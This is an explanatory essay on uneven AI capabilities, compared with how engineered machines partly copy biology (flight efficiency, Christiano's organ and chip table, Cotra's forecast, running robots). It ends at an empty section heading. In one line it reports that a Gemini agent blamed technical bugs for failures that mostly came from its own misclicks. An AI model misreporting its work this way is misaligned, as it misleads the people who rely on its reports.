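# Uneven AI Capabilities and the Record of Engineering That Partly Copies Biology

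## The question and the terms it needs

Aeroplanes and birds both fly, and each is far better than the other at some parts of flying. On 27 July 2026 an Airbus A350-1000ULR, an airliner built for very long routes, left Melbourne on a test flight and landed in Toulouse 24 hours and 24 minutes later. It flew 23,155 km without a stop, a record for an airliner, according to *Airbus A350-1000ULR bat le record des 23 155 km* (Brémont, 2026). The animal record belongs to a bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird that flew about 13,560 km from Alaska to Tasmania in October 2022, taking 11 days and one hour, according to Guinness World Records' *Longest non-stop migration by a bird*. The airliner flew further, at more than 18 times the bird's average speed, and the type will carry 238 passengers when the Australian airline Qantas puts it into service.

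The godwit, however, was only four months old and on its first migration, as the US Geological Survey (USGS) reported in *Juvenile bar-tailed godwit "B6" Sets World Record*. It had fuelled itself by feeding in a river delta. Airbus had to fit an extra tank of about 20,000 litres to its aircraft, which test crews from two companies flew from one long runway to another. A cracked airliner wing stays cracked until a mechanic mends it. An aeroplane has a lifting wing, as a bird does, but it doesn't flap, feed, heal or breed.

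Artificial intelligence (AI) also borrows from living things, since most AI systems use artificial neural networks, which are programs loosely inspired by brains. The best systems solve mathematical problems that almost no one can solve, yet they also make mistakes that few people would make. Will AI remain superhuman in some faculties and subhuman in others for a long time, just as aeroplanes surpass birds in some abilities and fall short in others? Or will its weaknesses disappear until it equals or beats people at everything?

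Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers of the AI company OpenAI, calls today's AI systems "ghosts" in his 2025 essay *Animals vs Ghosts*, which lnebres quotes in *speaking with ghosts*. He wrote that further training might make them more like animals, or they might stay permanently different and still change the world, in which case ghosts would be to animals what planes are to birds. An obvious flaw in the comparison is that aircraft makers don't want planes that reproduce like birds, whereas AI companies work hard to remove their systems' weaknesses.

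### Terms

Comparisons of this kind need a few fixed terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial copy | An engineered system that takes some working principles from an organism and leaves out others | An aeroplane, which has a lifting wing like a bird's but does not flap it |
| Faculty | A broad kind of ability | Vision, memory, movement or mathematical reasoning |
| Capability profile | A system's level on each of a list of faculties or tasks, with a separate measurement for each | One score for arithmetic, one for reading, one for driving |
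| Uneven (jagged) profile | A capability profile whose strengths and weaknesses differ markedly from the human pattern | A pocket calculator, which outdoes everyone at arithmetic and cannot read |
| Human baseline | The human performance that serves as the yardstick, from average adults or from experts | A chess program may beat most club players and lose to every grandmaster |
| Gap | A task on which the machine remains worse than the organism | Taking off from a mudflat, which godwits do and airliners cannot |
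| Floor and peak | A system's lowest and highest levels across its capability profile | A translation program with its peak in French and its floor in Navajo |
| Order of magnitude | A factor of ten | The airliner's 18-fold lead in speed is a little over one order of magnitude |

The size of a gap can depend heavily on how it is measured. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine flying machines. When efficiency was measured as mass times distance per unit of energy, the best animal was 2 to 8 times as efficient as the best machine. When it was measured as distance per unit of energy, the best animal was 3,000 to 20,000 times as efficient as the best machine.

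The choice of human baseline matters just as much. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) give a worked example in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles, using z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a result is above or below the human average. Gemini scored 1.99 above in mathematics and 1.02 below on the puzzles. But the mathematics baseline was an expert group, and the same answers would look far more impressive against average adults. The method also compares the model with people when neither has tools, although in practice both can use calculators and search engines. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call this a simplification.

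An AI system can have an uneven profile without being subhuman at anything. For example, a system slightly better than people at recognising objects and enormously better at algebra would be uneven but not subhuman at either. The claim that AI will remain subhuman in some faculties is therefore stronger than the claim that it will remain uneven.

People also disagree about AI because they look at different ends of the profile. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that some judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this choice tends to go with their overall view of what AI can do. Two people can agree on every score and still disagree about whether the best or worst performance should count more.

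### What neural networks take from brains

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains what neural networks borrow from the brain. A neural network simulates idealised neurons arranged in layers. The input, such as the pixels of a dog photograph, enters at the bottom. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes them upward, and the top layer outputs the answer, such as the dog's breed. Every connection between neurons has a strength, or weight. During training, a separate program measures the error in the answer, calculates how much to change each weight (a procedure called back-propagation), and adjusts the weights. Like the brain, the network has many simple connected units, and the strengths of their connections change with experience. Whether brains do anything like back-propagation is disputed.

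A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a text. It assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the word that came next. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had about 175 billion weights. Companies then train these models further to hold conversations, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, partly by having people choose the best of several answers. For mathematics and code, they can also use verifiable rewards, which are training signals based on answers that a program can check.

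An agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal, for instance by operating a computer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. One well-known benchmark, GSM8K, consists of more than eight thousand maths word problems at primary-school level.

The networks omit a great deal. Mitchell points out in The Yale Review that a language model has no body and no desires or motives of its own. People seek information and intervene in the world to get it, whereas next-word training feeds the model text that someone else has assembled. She acknowledges that most of the AI field has treated these omissions as irrelevant to intelligence, and that language at this scale captures an enormous amount about the physical and social worlds. The way to find out how much the omissions matter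 is therefore to look at what the systems can and cannot do.

AI models also largely lack the ability to learn over a lifetime. In an October 2025 interview, which Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy complained that you cannot simply tell a model something and expect it to remember. In the usual design, a model's weights stop changing when training ends. Developers can store notes for the model to read later, which helps, but the notes do not change the model the way ten years of practising a trade changes a person.

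Different pressures also shaped the abilities of brains and networks. In a December 2025 review quoted in hsu.cy (2025), Karpathy wrote that human neural networks were shaped for the survival of a tribe, while language models were shaped for imitating text, earning rewards on mathematics puzzles and winning users' votes. He thought this was why the models' abilities spike near tasks with checkable answers. The explanation is plausible and fits AI's strength in mathematics and code, but the contrast alone cannot show how severe AI's weaknesses are or how long they will last.

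### Four claims that people run together

Someone who calls AI jagged may mean that its capabilities are uneven now, that particular gaps will last, that the lasting gaps matter in practice, or that we can predict where they lie. These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept some and reject the rest.

Hardly anyone disputes that the profile is uneven now. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, collected examples for an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. In one, the best models of 2024 got about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions right, yet struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In another, a Gemini agent sold merchandise online but blamed technical bugs for problems that mostly came from its own misclicks. Such examples go out of date quickly, and Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can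 reframe the AI debate*, noted that many of the weaknesses people had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were already gone.

Whether particular gaps will last is much harder to say. Toner gives several reasons to expect it:

- Some work, such as business strategy or planning an event, offers no quick check of success and so no clean training signal.
- Some work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down in one place. Her example is a colleague who manages grants through awkward university portals, out-of-date guidance and a network of people who can approve exceptions.
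- Some settings contain adversaries who are trying to make the system fail.
- Some jobs need a body, or at least years of hands-on experience.

The main reply is that AI will eventually do AI research and will then fix whatever it is still bad at. Toner accepts that this may be right. Her position is compatible with AI surpassing people at most or all things in the long run, but she wants people to focus more on the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them.

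A profile can also stay uneven while individual gaps close. In the comparison by Morris and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on the visual puzzles, below the human average of 64.2%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%, while the lead in mathematics grew a little. Two tests are far too few for a general conclusion, but they show why a profile that is uneven in two successive years may not have the same weaknesses in both.

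"Long" can be measured in calendar years or against the pace of AI progress. In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy estimated that it would take about a decade to work through the faults that kept agents from replacing human workers, including the lack of continual learning. A weakness that lasts three years may persist through several generations of models while other abilities improve dramatically. A hospital buying software will care about calendar years, but for someone who wants to know whether AI can automate its own research before it can run a laboratory, the order of events matters more than the dates.

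A lasting gap in a system's abilities may matter a great deal or hardly at all. Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, argues that a system that cannot do one critical sub-task may be unable to automate a whole workflow, even if it does the rest well. Removing that bottleneck may suddenly open up a whole category of work to automation. But some gaps do no harm, as with aircraft, whose inability to perch has not hurt airlines. Toner suggests that people and AI working together may remain useful for quite a while because people can cover for the system's weaknesses. If that is easy to arrange, even a permanent gap may matter little.

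We could be confident that gaps will exist and still have little ability to predict where. The economist Joshua Gans told Metz that "we don't always know where the gaps are". Toner's list and Karpathy's point about checkable answers are attempts at such a forecast, and so is Moravec's paradox, an older observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines. These rules identify broad areas of weakness, but no one could have used them to predict a specific failure that Metz reports. When a software engineer asked leading systems whether to walk or drive to a repair shop 50 metres away to have a car repaired, they advised him to walk.

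### The word "jagged"

The word "jagged" was applied to people before it was applied to AI. In EdSurge's *Ever Feel Just ‘Average’?* (2017), Todd Rose set out a "jaggedness principle", which holds that people's many dimensions are less closely related than we assume, so everyone has a "jagged profile". A tall person, for example, need not be heavy or broad-shouldered. Education Next's *The Not-So-Golden Mean*, a review of Rose's book on the subject, reports that the US Air Force measured 4,000 pilots on ten physical characteristics and found none who was average on all of them. Body measurements are little evidence about the mind, but the review adds that two people with the same IQ may score quite differently in arithmetic and vocabulary.

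In AI, the phrase "jagged technological frontier" dates from a September 2023 paper, co-written by Ethan Mollick, on an experiment with management consultants. On 25 July 2024 Karpathy posted about "jagged intelligence", a term he believed he had coined. He meant that leading language models could solve complex mathematical problems but also fail at "very dumb" ones, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Mollick replied within three minutes to point out the earlier paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it (O'Toole 2026, *Phrase*). By June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was speaking of "artificial jagged intelligence" (Jagged Peaks).

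Karpathy contrasted the machines with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities, he wrote, are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. This claim can be reconciled with Rose's principle, despite their apparent conflict, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but the correlation is loose enough that every individual still has strong and weak points.

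Morris and colleagues take account of this by using groups of people as the baseline. A group also does better at some tasks than others, because some tasks are harder for nearly everyone, and a machine with the same pattern counts as smooth. They call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric" because it is measured against people. If the baseline were a pocket calculator, people would count as jagged, since they can recognise a face at a glance but are slow to multiply two five-digit numbers.

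## Measured comparisons of machines and organisms

In December 2019 AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, began to collect data on problems that both evolution and engineers have worked on. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 candidates, including flying, jumping, sticking to surfaces, pumping blood, detecting light, producing sound and storing energy. For each problem, the group planned to find the best natural and engineered solutions, track the engineered ones over time and answer five questions:

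- How long do engineers take to reach half of nature's best performance, to match it, and then to double or triple it?
- What does their progress look like around the point where they draw level?
- When a machine first matches an organism, how much energy or mass does it need by comparison?
- How much longer do engineers take to find a machine that is also more efficient?
- How similar is the design of the first equally good machine to the organism's?

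The more similar the answers were across problems, the more strongly AI Impacts would expect AI to follow the same pattern. The question about design is the most relevant to partial copies, because answering it would show how much of an organism engineers have to copy to equal it. The project page still lists no results. The group has completed its study of flight, but that study compares efficiency without tracking how efficiency changed over time.

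### Butterflies, albatrosses and airliners

The flight study uses two measures of efficiency: distance per unit of energy, and mass times distance per unit of energy. Only the second accounts for a flyer's mass, so a heavier flyer scores higher on it than a lighter one that covers the same distance with the same energy.

AI Impacts started with the Boeing 747-400 and two animals that fly long distances but have very different bodies, the monarch butterfly and the wandering albatross. It then looked for machines that use little energy. The Spirit of Butt's Farm is a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol, and the Gossamer Albatross is a human-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel. A paramotor is a paraglider whose pilot wears a motor and propeller. The table gives the central estimates, with the low and high ones in brackets where they differ. The last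 column gives the flyer's mass, which is the first score divided by the second.

| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m per joule) | Distance per energy (m per kilojoule) | Implied mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 (0.065–0.36) | 350,000 (100,000–600,000) | 0.6 g |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 (1.4–3.0) | 240 | 9 kg |
| Spirit of Butt's Farm | 0.12 (0.086–0.16) | 32 | 4 kg |
| Gossamer Albatross | 0.32 (0.19–0.46) | 3.3 (2–4.6) | 97 kg |
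| Paramotor | 0.079 (0.058–0.1) | 0.36 | 220 kg |
| Wright Model B | 0.078 (0.036–0.12) | 0.16 (0.1–0.21) | 490 kg |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 (0.022–0.061) | 0.13 (0.08–0.18) | 320 kg |
| P-51 Mustang | 0.38 (0.25–0.5) | 0.083 (0.073–0.092) | 4.6 tonnes |
| Vickers Vimy | 0.17 (0.081–0.25) | 0.038 (0.025–0.05) | 4.5 tonnes |
| Airbus A320 | 0.47 (0.33–0.61) | 0.0078 | 60 tonnes |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 (0.39–0.83) | 0.0021 | 290 tonnes |

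The animals' 2- to 8-fold lead on mass times distance comes from comparing the albatross with the 747. The 2-fold figure sets the worst estimate for the bird against the best for the airliner, and the 8-fold figure sets the bird's best against the airliner's worst. The far larger lead on distance alone comes from comparing the monarch butterfly with the model aeroplane.

The flyers also rank differently on the two measures. Among the machines, the 747 ranks first on mass times distance and last on distance alone. The monarch ranks first among all the flyers on distance, but on the central estimates four machines beat it on mass times distance.

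Mass explains most of this. The 747 weighs about 500 million times as much as the butterfly, so leaving mass out of the comparison greatly favours the butterfly. The monarch also travels roughly 11,000 times as far per unit of energy as the model aeroplane, but nearly all of that lead comes from its being about 6,000 times lighter. On mass times distance per unit of energy, the monarch is only about 1.75 times as good, and multiplying that by the difference in mass gives the full lead.

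Which measure is more useful depends on the job. Someone designing a very small drone might care about distance per unit of energy, whereas an airline cares about the energy it takes to move a passenger. Neither measure counts payload, and the monarch would do very badly on one that did.

Physics keeps the scores on mass times distance fairly close together. A flyer's glide ratio is the distance it glides forward for each metre of height it loses. An aircraft with a glide ratio of 17 needs a forward push equal to one seventeenth of its weight to stay level. In steady flight, this gives:

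mass × distance ÷ energy = glide ratio × efficiency ÷ *g*

Here efficiency is the share of the fuel or food energy that goes into pushing the flyer forward, and *g* is the strength of gravity, 9.8 newtons per kilogram. A 747 has a glide ratio of about 17 and an efficiency of about 35%, which gives 0.6, as in the table. AI Impacts noticed that the scores fell within a narrow band and suspected that this was natural "for some reason". Much of the reason is that the scores depend on glide ratio and efficiency, which vary far less than mass does.

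An albatross has a glide ratio of around 20, and its muscles turn perhaps a quarter of food energy into work, so in still air it should score about 0.5, slightly less than the 747. Its actual score is 2.2, probably because it also takes energy from the wind, which AI Impacts did not count as energy spent. Soaring gives the albatross an advantage over airliners, which don't do it, but it is not evidence that the bird has a much better wing or engine.

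The monarch's numbers are very rough. *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the study, describes how researchers in 1979 estimated the butterfly's flight performance by sticking plasticine to dead monarchs to restore their weight and balance, then throwing them across a room by hand. The post concludes that "Evolution mostly won". AI Impacts called the results only weak evidence about what engineers or evolution could achieve, since there were few examples and neither engineering nor evolution had optimized purely for either measure.

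### From kidneys to computer chips

A broader comparison covers artificial organs, solar panels, computer chips and cameras. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reprints it as "Paul's table", named after the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The table's source document is undated, but it links to an August 2018 article, and a forecast published in July 2020 drew on it.

Christiano scored each machine in powers of ten, so "2 worse" means about 100 times worse than the biological counterpart. Payback time is how long something must run before it has collected or stored as much energy as it took to make.

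| Comparison | Measure | Score in the table | Estimate in the accompanying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine and kidney | Energy use | 3 worse | 2 to 3 worse |
| Artificial heart and heart | Energy use | 1 to 2 worse | 1 to 2 worse |
| Solar panel and plant | Efficiency | 1 better | "A little bit" better |
| Solar panel and plant | Payback time | 4 worse | 4 worse |
| Fuel synthesis and liver | Payback time | 2 worse | 3 worse |
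| V100 chip and brain | Operations per watt | 1 to 2 worse | 1 to 2 worse |
| V100 chip and brain | Energy cost of manufacture | 4 worse | 5 worse |
| Camera sensor and eye | Performance for a given power | 3 to 4 worse | About 3 worse |
| Locomotion | Energy use | 2 worse | No calculation |

Christiano concluded that human artefacts are typically 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than their biological counterparts, with manufacturing costs adding a further factor of 100 to 10,000. He found the gap surprisingly small and consistent, but it is less consistent than he suggests. Alexander points out that the estimates span five orders of magnitude and would have looked different a few decades earlier.

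The table and its text also disagree in several places. For solar efficiency, panels are ahead by a factor of ten in the table but only slightly ahead in the text. The fuel row compares turning electricity into liquefied gas with turning sugar into fat in the liver. According to the text, the equipment takes about 20,000 hours to return the energy used to make it, while the liver takes about 12. The difference is a factor of more than 1,000, but the table lists it as 100.

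Some individual estimates are easy to challenge. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which averages 170 watts over the whole week. Christiano guessed that kidneys use about half a watt, because they make up about 0.5% of the body's mass. But kidneys use far more energy for their mass than most tissue does, around 7 to 10% of what the body uses at rest. That would be 6 to 8 watts, so the machine would use only 20 to 30 times as much power.

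The estimate in the camera row depends heavily on how several measures are combined. Compared with the eye, a 2003 sensor used about ten times as much power, had a tenth of the temporal resolution and was about 100 times less precise. Multiplying these differences makes the camera at least 10,000 times worse. Christiano reduced the estimate because the eye does not achieve all its best figures at once. For example, it sees fine detail only at the centre of the visual field, and it probably loses sharpness in dim light before it loses colour.

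#### Turning prices into energy

To compare manufacturing costs, Christiano converted each machine's price into energy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. For organs, he estimated the energy in their fats and proteins.

A $15,000 dialysis machine can support 15 people, so each person's share costs $1,000, equivalent to 20,000 kWh. A 150-gram kidney contains about 0.2 kWh, so the ratio is about 100,000 to 1. Christiano reduced it to about 10,000 to 1 because licensing and an inefficient industry inflate the machine's price.

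Solar panels cost about $1 per watt of capacity, including installation. At the same exchange rate, that is equivalent to 20 kWh per watt, which takes 20,000 hours of full output to produce. With five hours of strong sun a day, that is 4,000 days, or about 11 years. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, so panels take about 8,000 times as long to produce the energy equivalent of their price.

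Prices include wages, patents and profit as well as energy, so this method favours organisms. Christiano thought it might exaggerate evolution's advantage by up to a factor of ten, and the solar row suggests that he was about right. Studies that count the energy used to make solar panels usually find that the panels generate the same amount in around a year, which would reduce the gap from about 8,000 to about 700.

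The estimates for organisms may be even less reliable. Christiano's figure for the cost of growing a leaf implied that a plant should recover that cost in about a minute. Even the fastest-growing plants take half a day to double, so his method was off by a factor of several hundred in a case he could check.

#### The chip row today

The V100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Christiano put it at 50 trillion operations per second on 300 watts, and the brain at perhaps 1,000 trillion on 20 watts, which makes the brain about 300 times as efficient. He then lowered that ratio to between 10 and 100, partly because the brain may do fewer operations and partly because the chip works with more precise numbers than a brain probably needs.

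Chips have improved since. Data centres began installing Nvidia's B200 around the start of 2025. Nvidia rates it at about 2,250 trillion operations per second at the same precision, on 1,000 watts. Chips rarely reach their rated speed, and Christiano's figure for the V100 was about 40% of its rating. If the B200 also runs at 40% of its rating, the brain's lead falls from a factor of 300 to about 55. Christiano's other adjustments would reduce it to between 2 and 20.

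Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. A report by Joe Carlsmith, which Alexander summarises, put the figure between 10^13 and 10^17 per second. If the low estimate is right, the B200 is already about twice as efficient as the brain, but if the high estimate is right, the brain is more than 5,000 times as efficient as the B200. This uncertainty is far larger than the entire gain in chip efficiency between the V100 and the B200.

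Nearly every row in the table measures the resources a task takes, not whether a machine can do it. Dialysis keeps people alive despite using far more energy than a kidney. Similarly, an AI system that uses 50 times as much energy as a brain may still do the work well, and its owner can often pay the electricity bill. The table is therefore weak evidence about which faculties AI will lack.

### Solar cells and leaves

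The solar row is the only one in which the machine outperforms the organism, and plant scientists and solar researchers have examined this comparison together. Blankenship, Tiede and Barber (2011), in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*, trace much of the confusion to the word "efficiency". For a solar cell, it usually means electrical power out divided by sunlight in, at peak brightness. A plant stores energy in chemical bonds over a whole growing season and uses much of it to stay alive and reproduce.

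To make the two comparable, they imagined solar panels that also store energy, by splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen. This takes almost exactly as much energy as the equivalent step in photosynthesis. The panels of the time converted about 18% of peak sunlight. Over a year, changes in the sun's angle reduced that to 95% of its value, and the best commercial water-splitting equipment was about 80% efficient:

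0.18 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.14

The panels and the equipment also work at different voltages, which can waste another 20 to 30%. That leaves an overall efficiency of about 10 to 11%.

Crops typically store no more than 1% of the solar energy they receive in a year, and microalgae in tanks store about 3%. Over short periods of rapid growth, plants reach 3.5 to 4.3% and algae perhaps 5 to 7%. The solar panels are therefore at least ten times as efficient as crops over a year, but only two or three times as efficient as photosynthesis at its best. Christiano's table fits the yearly comparison, while his text is closer to the short-term comparison.

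Panels have improved since 2011, and good commercial ones now convert about 23% of sunlight, which would raise the result of the same calculation to between 12 and 14%. In 2025 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi announced a cell that converts almost 35%. It can exceed the limit of about 32% for a cell with a single light-absorbing junction in ordinary sunlight because it has two junctions, made of different materials that absorb different parts of the spectrum.

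Plants also have two light-capturing systems, but both absorb much the same colours. Blankenship and colleagues estimate that this competition cuts the efficiency of photosynthesis nearly in half. Leaves have other limitations too:

- They use only visible light, which carries about half of the energy in sunlight.
- In full sun, they may have to get rid of up to 80% of the energy they absorb, to avoid damage.
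- The enzyme that captures carbon dioxide sometimes captures oxygen instead, and recovering from this can use up to a quarter of the stored energy.
- Growth and maintenance take at least another 30%.

Some of this waste may help the plant. For instance, a leaf that absorbs more light than it can use shades its competitors, and natural selection favours reproduction rather than yield per field. Plants also inherited some of their chemistry from ancestors that did not photosynthesise, and that chemistry is poorly suited to photosynthesis.

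Engineers could ignore all of these constraints. A solar panel doesn't have to grow, defend itself or make seeds, so they could choose its materials purely for converting light. It is more efficient than a plant partly because it lacks the machinery to repair or reproduce itself. Solar devices also don't make the range of complex carbon compounds that plants do.

*Shedding Light on Solar Fuel Efficiencies* (2011), a published response to the review, agreed that it was useful to analyse what limits each system, but objected that a single figure of merit could hide other important considerations, lead people to pick a winner too early and discourage research on alternatives. Blankenship and colleagues had already said that the most efficient technology might not be the best choice, because land, water, capital and waste also matter. The response is a good argument against choosing an energy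 source by efficiency alone, but it does not show that the efficiency comparison is wrong.

### How a forecast of AI used the comparisons

These comparisons had some influence on one of the best-known AI forecasts, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to estimate when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, and reached a median date of about 2050.

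Her main method started from a central estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need about 10^16, or ten times as many, to do comparable work.

Alexander describes two comparisons behind this tenfold penalty. One was Christiano's table, and the other matched AI systems with animals that have similar computing power, such as a StarCraft-playing program with a honeybee. Cotra judged the program and the bee about equally impressive, but Alexander could not see which ability was being compared.

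The penalty affects the forecast through a formula for the computation needed in training:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the number of operations the model performs while processing one second's worth of human experience. *P* is its number of parameters, or weights. *H* is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse, and *K* and α describe how the amount of training data needed grows with model size. Cotra assumed that *P* rises in proportion to *F*. Multiplying *F* by ten therefore multiplies the training computation by 10^(1+α), which is at most 100 if α is no greater than 1.

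A factor of 100 moves the forecast date by only a few years. Looking back at the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander calculates that Cotra expected the effective computation available for training to grow 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about three and a half years. The actual growth was 10.7-fold a year, which shortens that to about two years. Most of Cotra's error came from assuming that better algorithms would make training 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the true figure was about 3.

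Comparisons with other technologies also affected a smaller part of the forecast, which equated training an AI with a human childhood. According to a 2022 summary of the report by the research organisation Epoch AI, a direct calculation gave about 10^27 operations. Cotra raised this to about 10^28, partly because engineered things tend to be less efficient than natural ones. She gave this approach a weight of 5%.

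In a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph raised a more basic problem with the comparisons. He noted that Cotra had put AI at about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, before settling on the smaller penalty. Her reference points included kidneys, leaves and the V100. He argued that most of these had little to do with the state of machine-learning algorithms in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

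Cotra needed to know how many operations an AI system requires to do what a brain does. The chip row gives the electricity used per operation, so it does not supply that number, even though it looks more relevant than the kidney row. Either the chip's efficiency or the algorithm could improve tenfold without any change in the other.

### Missing cases and rough numbers

AI Impacts studied only two flying animals. It wanted to include very small drones, which might have been unusually efficient, but could not find data on them. Christiano's table has nine rows, two of which concern the same chip and two the same solar panels. The locomotion row lists things to look into but gives no calculation, though later work has compared running robots with animals part by part.

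Christiano's calculations also contain clear mistakes. He gave an ordinary rooftop panel an area of about ten square metres, but its 60 cells, each 156 millimetres square, cover only about one and a half. After this correction, leaves are about 350 times lighter than panels of the same area, rather than the 50 times he calculated. He called many of his numbers guesses and wanted a more representative sample, though he admitted it was hard to say what that would mean.

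The choice of cases probably matters more than any single mistake, because leaving out the organs that engineers have not managed to replace makes the typical gap look smaller than it is. Christiano pointed out that for many organs, a machine 100 times less efficient than the original would be useless as an implant, so there is little investment and no one has tried to compete. The table omits those organs. It also omits the liver's chemical processing, because many of the liver's functions are too poorly understood to replicate, and the small intestine, which he thought would be much harder to replace inside a body than to imitate outside one.

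Other omissions favour the organisms. AI Impacts' original list included travelling quickly, building tall structures and lifting heavy things, and the best machines far outperform any animal at all three. Christiano's table omits all three and mostly measures energy use and manufacturing cost. Animals have to find their own food and grow their own parts, so evolution has strongly favoured saving energy and material, whereas engineers can often use more fuel or a bigger motor.

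## Running robots: better parts, and for years a worse whole

Christiano's table has no calculation for locomotion, but a team of roboticists and biologists has since compared running robots with animals part by part. In *Why animals can outrun robots*, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why animals ran so much better than machines whose parts seemed at least as good. They define "running" as any movement in which limbs repeatedly touch and leave the ground, which includes walking and jumping. Animals were ahead even though they have to grow from a single cell, mend their own bones and carry everything they need to reproduce.

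The team compared animals and robots on three axes:

- **Range** is how far a runner can travel on its own in a given environment.
- **Agility** covers running speed, jumping height, turning and recovering from a shove.
- **Robustness** is how well range and agility hold up when something changes, such as the ground, the load or the number of working legs.

Ranger held the record for range, walking 65 km in 31 hours on one battery charge. It used half as much energy for its weight as a walking person does. But it walked on a smooth track, where a small rock could have tripped it, and an average person has enough fat to keep walking long after Ranger's batteries are flat. On even ground, some robots came close to the speed of animals their own size, but animals were faster at every size. Animals were also far more robust. Rhinoceros beetles can carry 30 times their own weight without tiring,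 whereas a large load or a damaged leg sharply reduced what robots could do.

The study ranks runners on these axes in a diagram without measured scores. In a commentary titled *Why can animals outrun robots?*, Burden (2024) explains that the team had planned to score individual animals and robots. They dropped the plan partly because the available measures of agility and robustness were inadequate, and partly because they did not want to embarrass colleagues whose robots would score badly. Few people in 2024 would have disputed that animals were ahead, but the study does not show by how much.

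### Five parts compared

Burden and colleagues divided each runner into a power supply, a frame, actuators (the muscles or motors that move it), sensors and a control system. The table gives the main figures from *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, 2024). Torque is turning force, and strain is the change in an object's length divided by its original length.

| Part | Measure | Animal | Machine |
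|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Stored energy (kWh/kg) | Fat: 6.7 | Battery: 0.2; petrol engine: 2.7 |
| Power | Delivered power (kW/kg) | Metabolism: 1.2 | Battery: 10.9; petrol engine: 0.2 |
| Power | Refuelling rate (kW/kg) | Digestion: 0.8 | Battery: 0.2; petrol: 28,500 |
| Frame | Stiffness ÷ density (MPa·m³/kg) | Bone: 9.7 | Carbon fibre: 71 |
| Frame | Strength ÷ density (kPa·m³/kg) | Bone: 85 | Carbon fibre: 516 |
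| Actuators | Peak torque (N·m/kg) | Muscle: 6–133 | Electric motor: 14–164 |
| Actuators | Power (W/kg) | Muscle: 50–350 | Electric motor: 1,000–10,000 |
| Sensors | Faintest detectable light | 1 photon | 1 photon |
| Sensors | Smallest detectable strain | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Control | Signal delay, as a share of the limb's natural swing time | Nerve: 0.4% | Network cable: 0.0005% |
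| Control | Number of neurons | 1 million to 86 billion | 10,000 to 1 million |

Animals have their clearest advantage in energy storage. On these figures, fat holds about 33 times as much useful energy per kilogram as a battery, although the main paper puts the ratio at 50. Neither ratio accounts for the energy lost in producing movement. Muscle fibres convert about 30% of the energy into movement and motors can convert more than 90%, so the advantage after conversion is closer to 11 times. *Achieving animal endurance in robots through advanced energy storage* (Shi and Pikul, 2025) similarly finds that robots move about as efficiently as animals but store less than a tenth as much energy per kilogram.

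For its density, carbon fibre is about seven times as stiff as bone and six times as strong. Bone has advantages that these measures don't capture, such as an internal structure that stops cracks from spreading.

The figures make motors look better than they are, because the best torque and the best power come from different devices. A bare motor can deliver thousands of watts per kilogram, but it spins too fast and too weakly to drive a leg directly. It usually needs gears or a screw, and the added weight removes much of its advantage over muscle. The device with the highest torque, a powered ankle from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, delivers only 329 watts per kilogram. That is still two to six times as much as the leg muscles in the supplement, but another motor with a screw drive delivers 94, the same as a frog's leg.

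Engineered strain sensors can detect far smaller changes than an animal's can, but animals have many more sensors. The main paper gives a figure of about 200,000 touch receptors for a person, while the supplement gives 20,000. Robots usually have fewer than 100 comparable sensors, often one per joint. With so many sensors, an animal can feel the ground at any point of contact and keep running when some fail.

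Signals take about 900 times as long to travel along a nerve as along a network cable, after adjusting for limb size. But brains have vastly more neurons than any chip with artificial neurons that fire in pulses, as real ones do. It is unclear how many neurons running requires, since some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400. Most robots use ordinary processors instead, and Burden knows of no rigorous way to compare a transistor with a neuron.

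### The imagined cyborg

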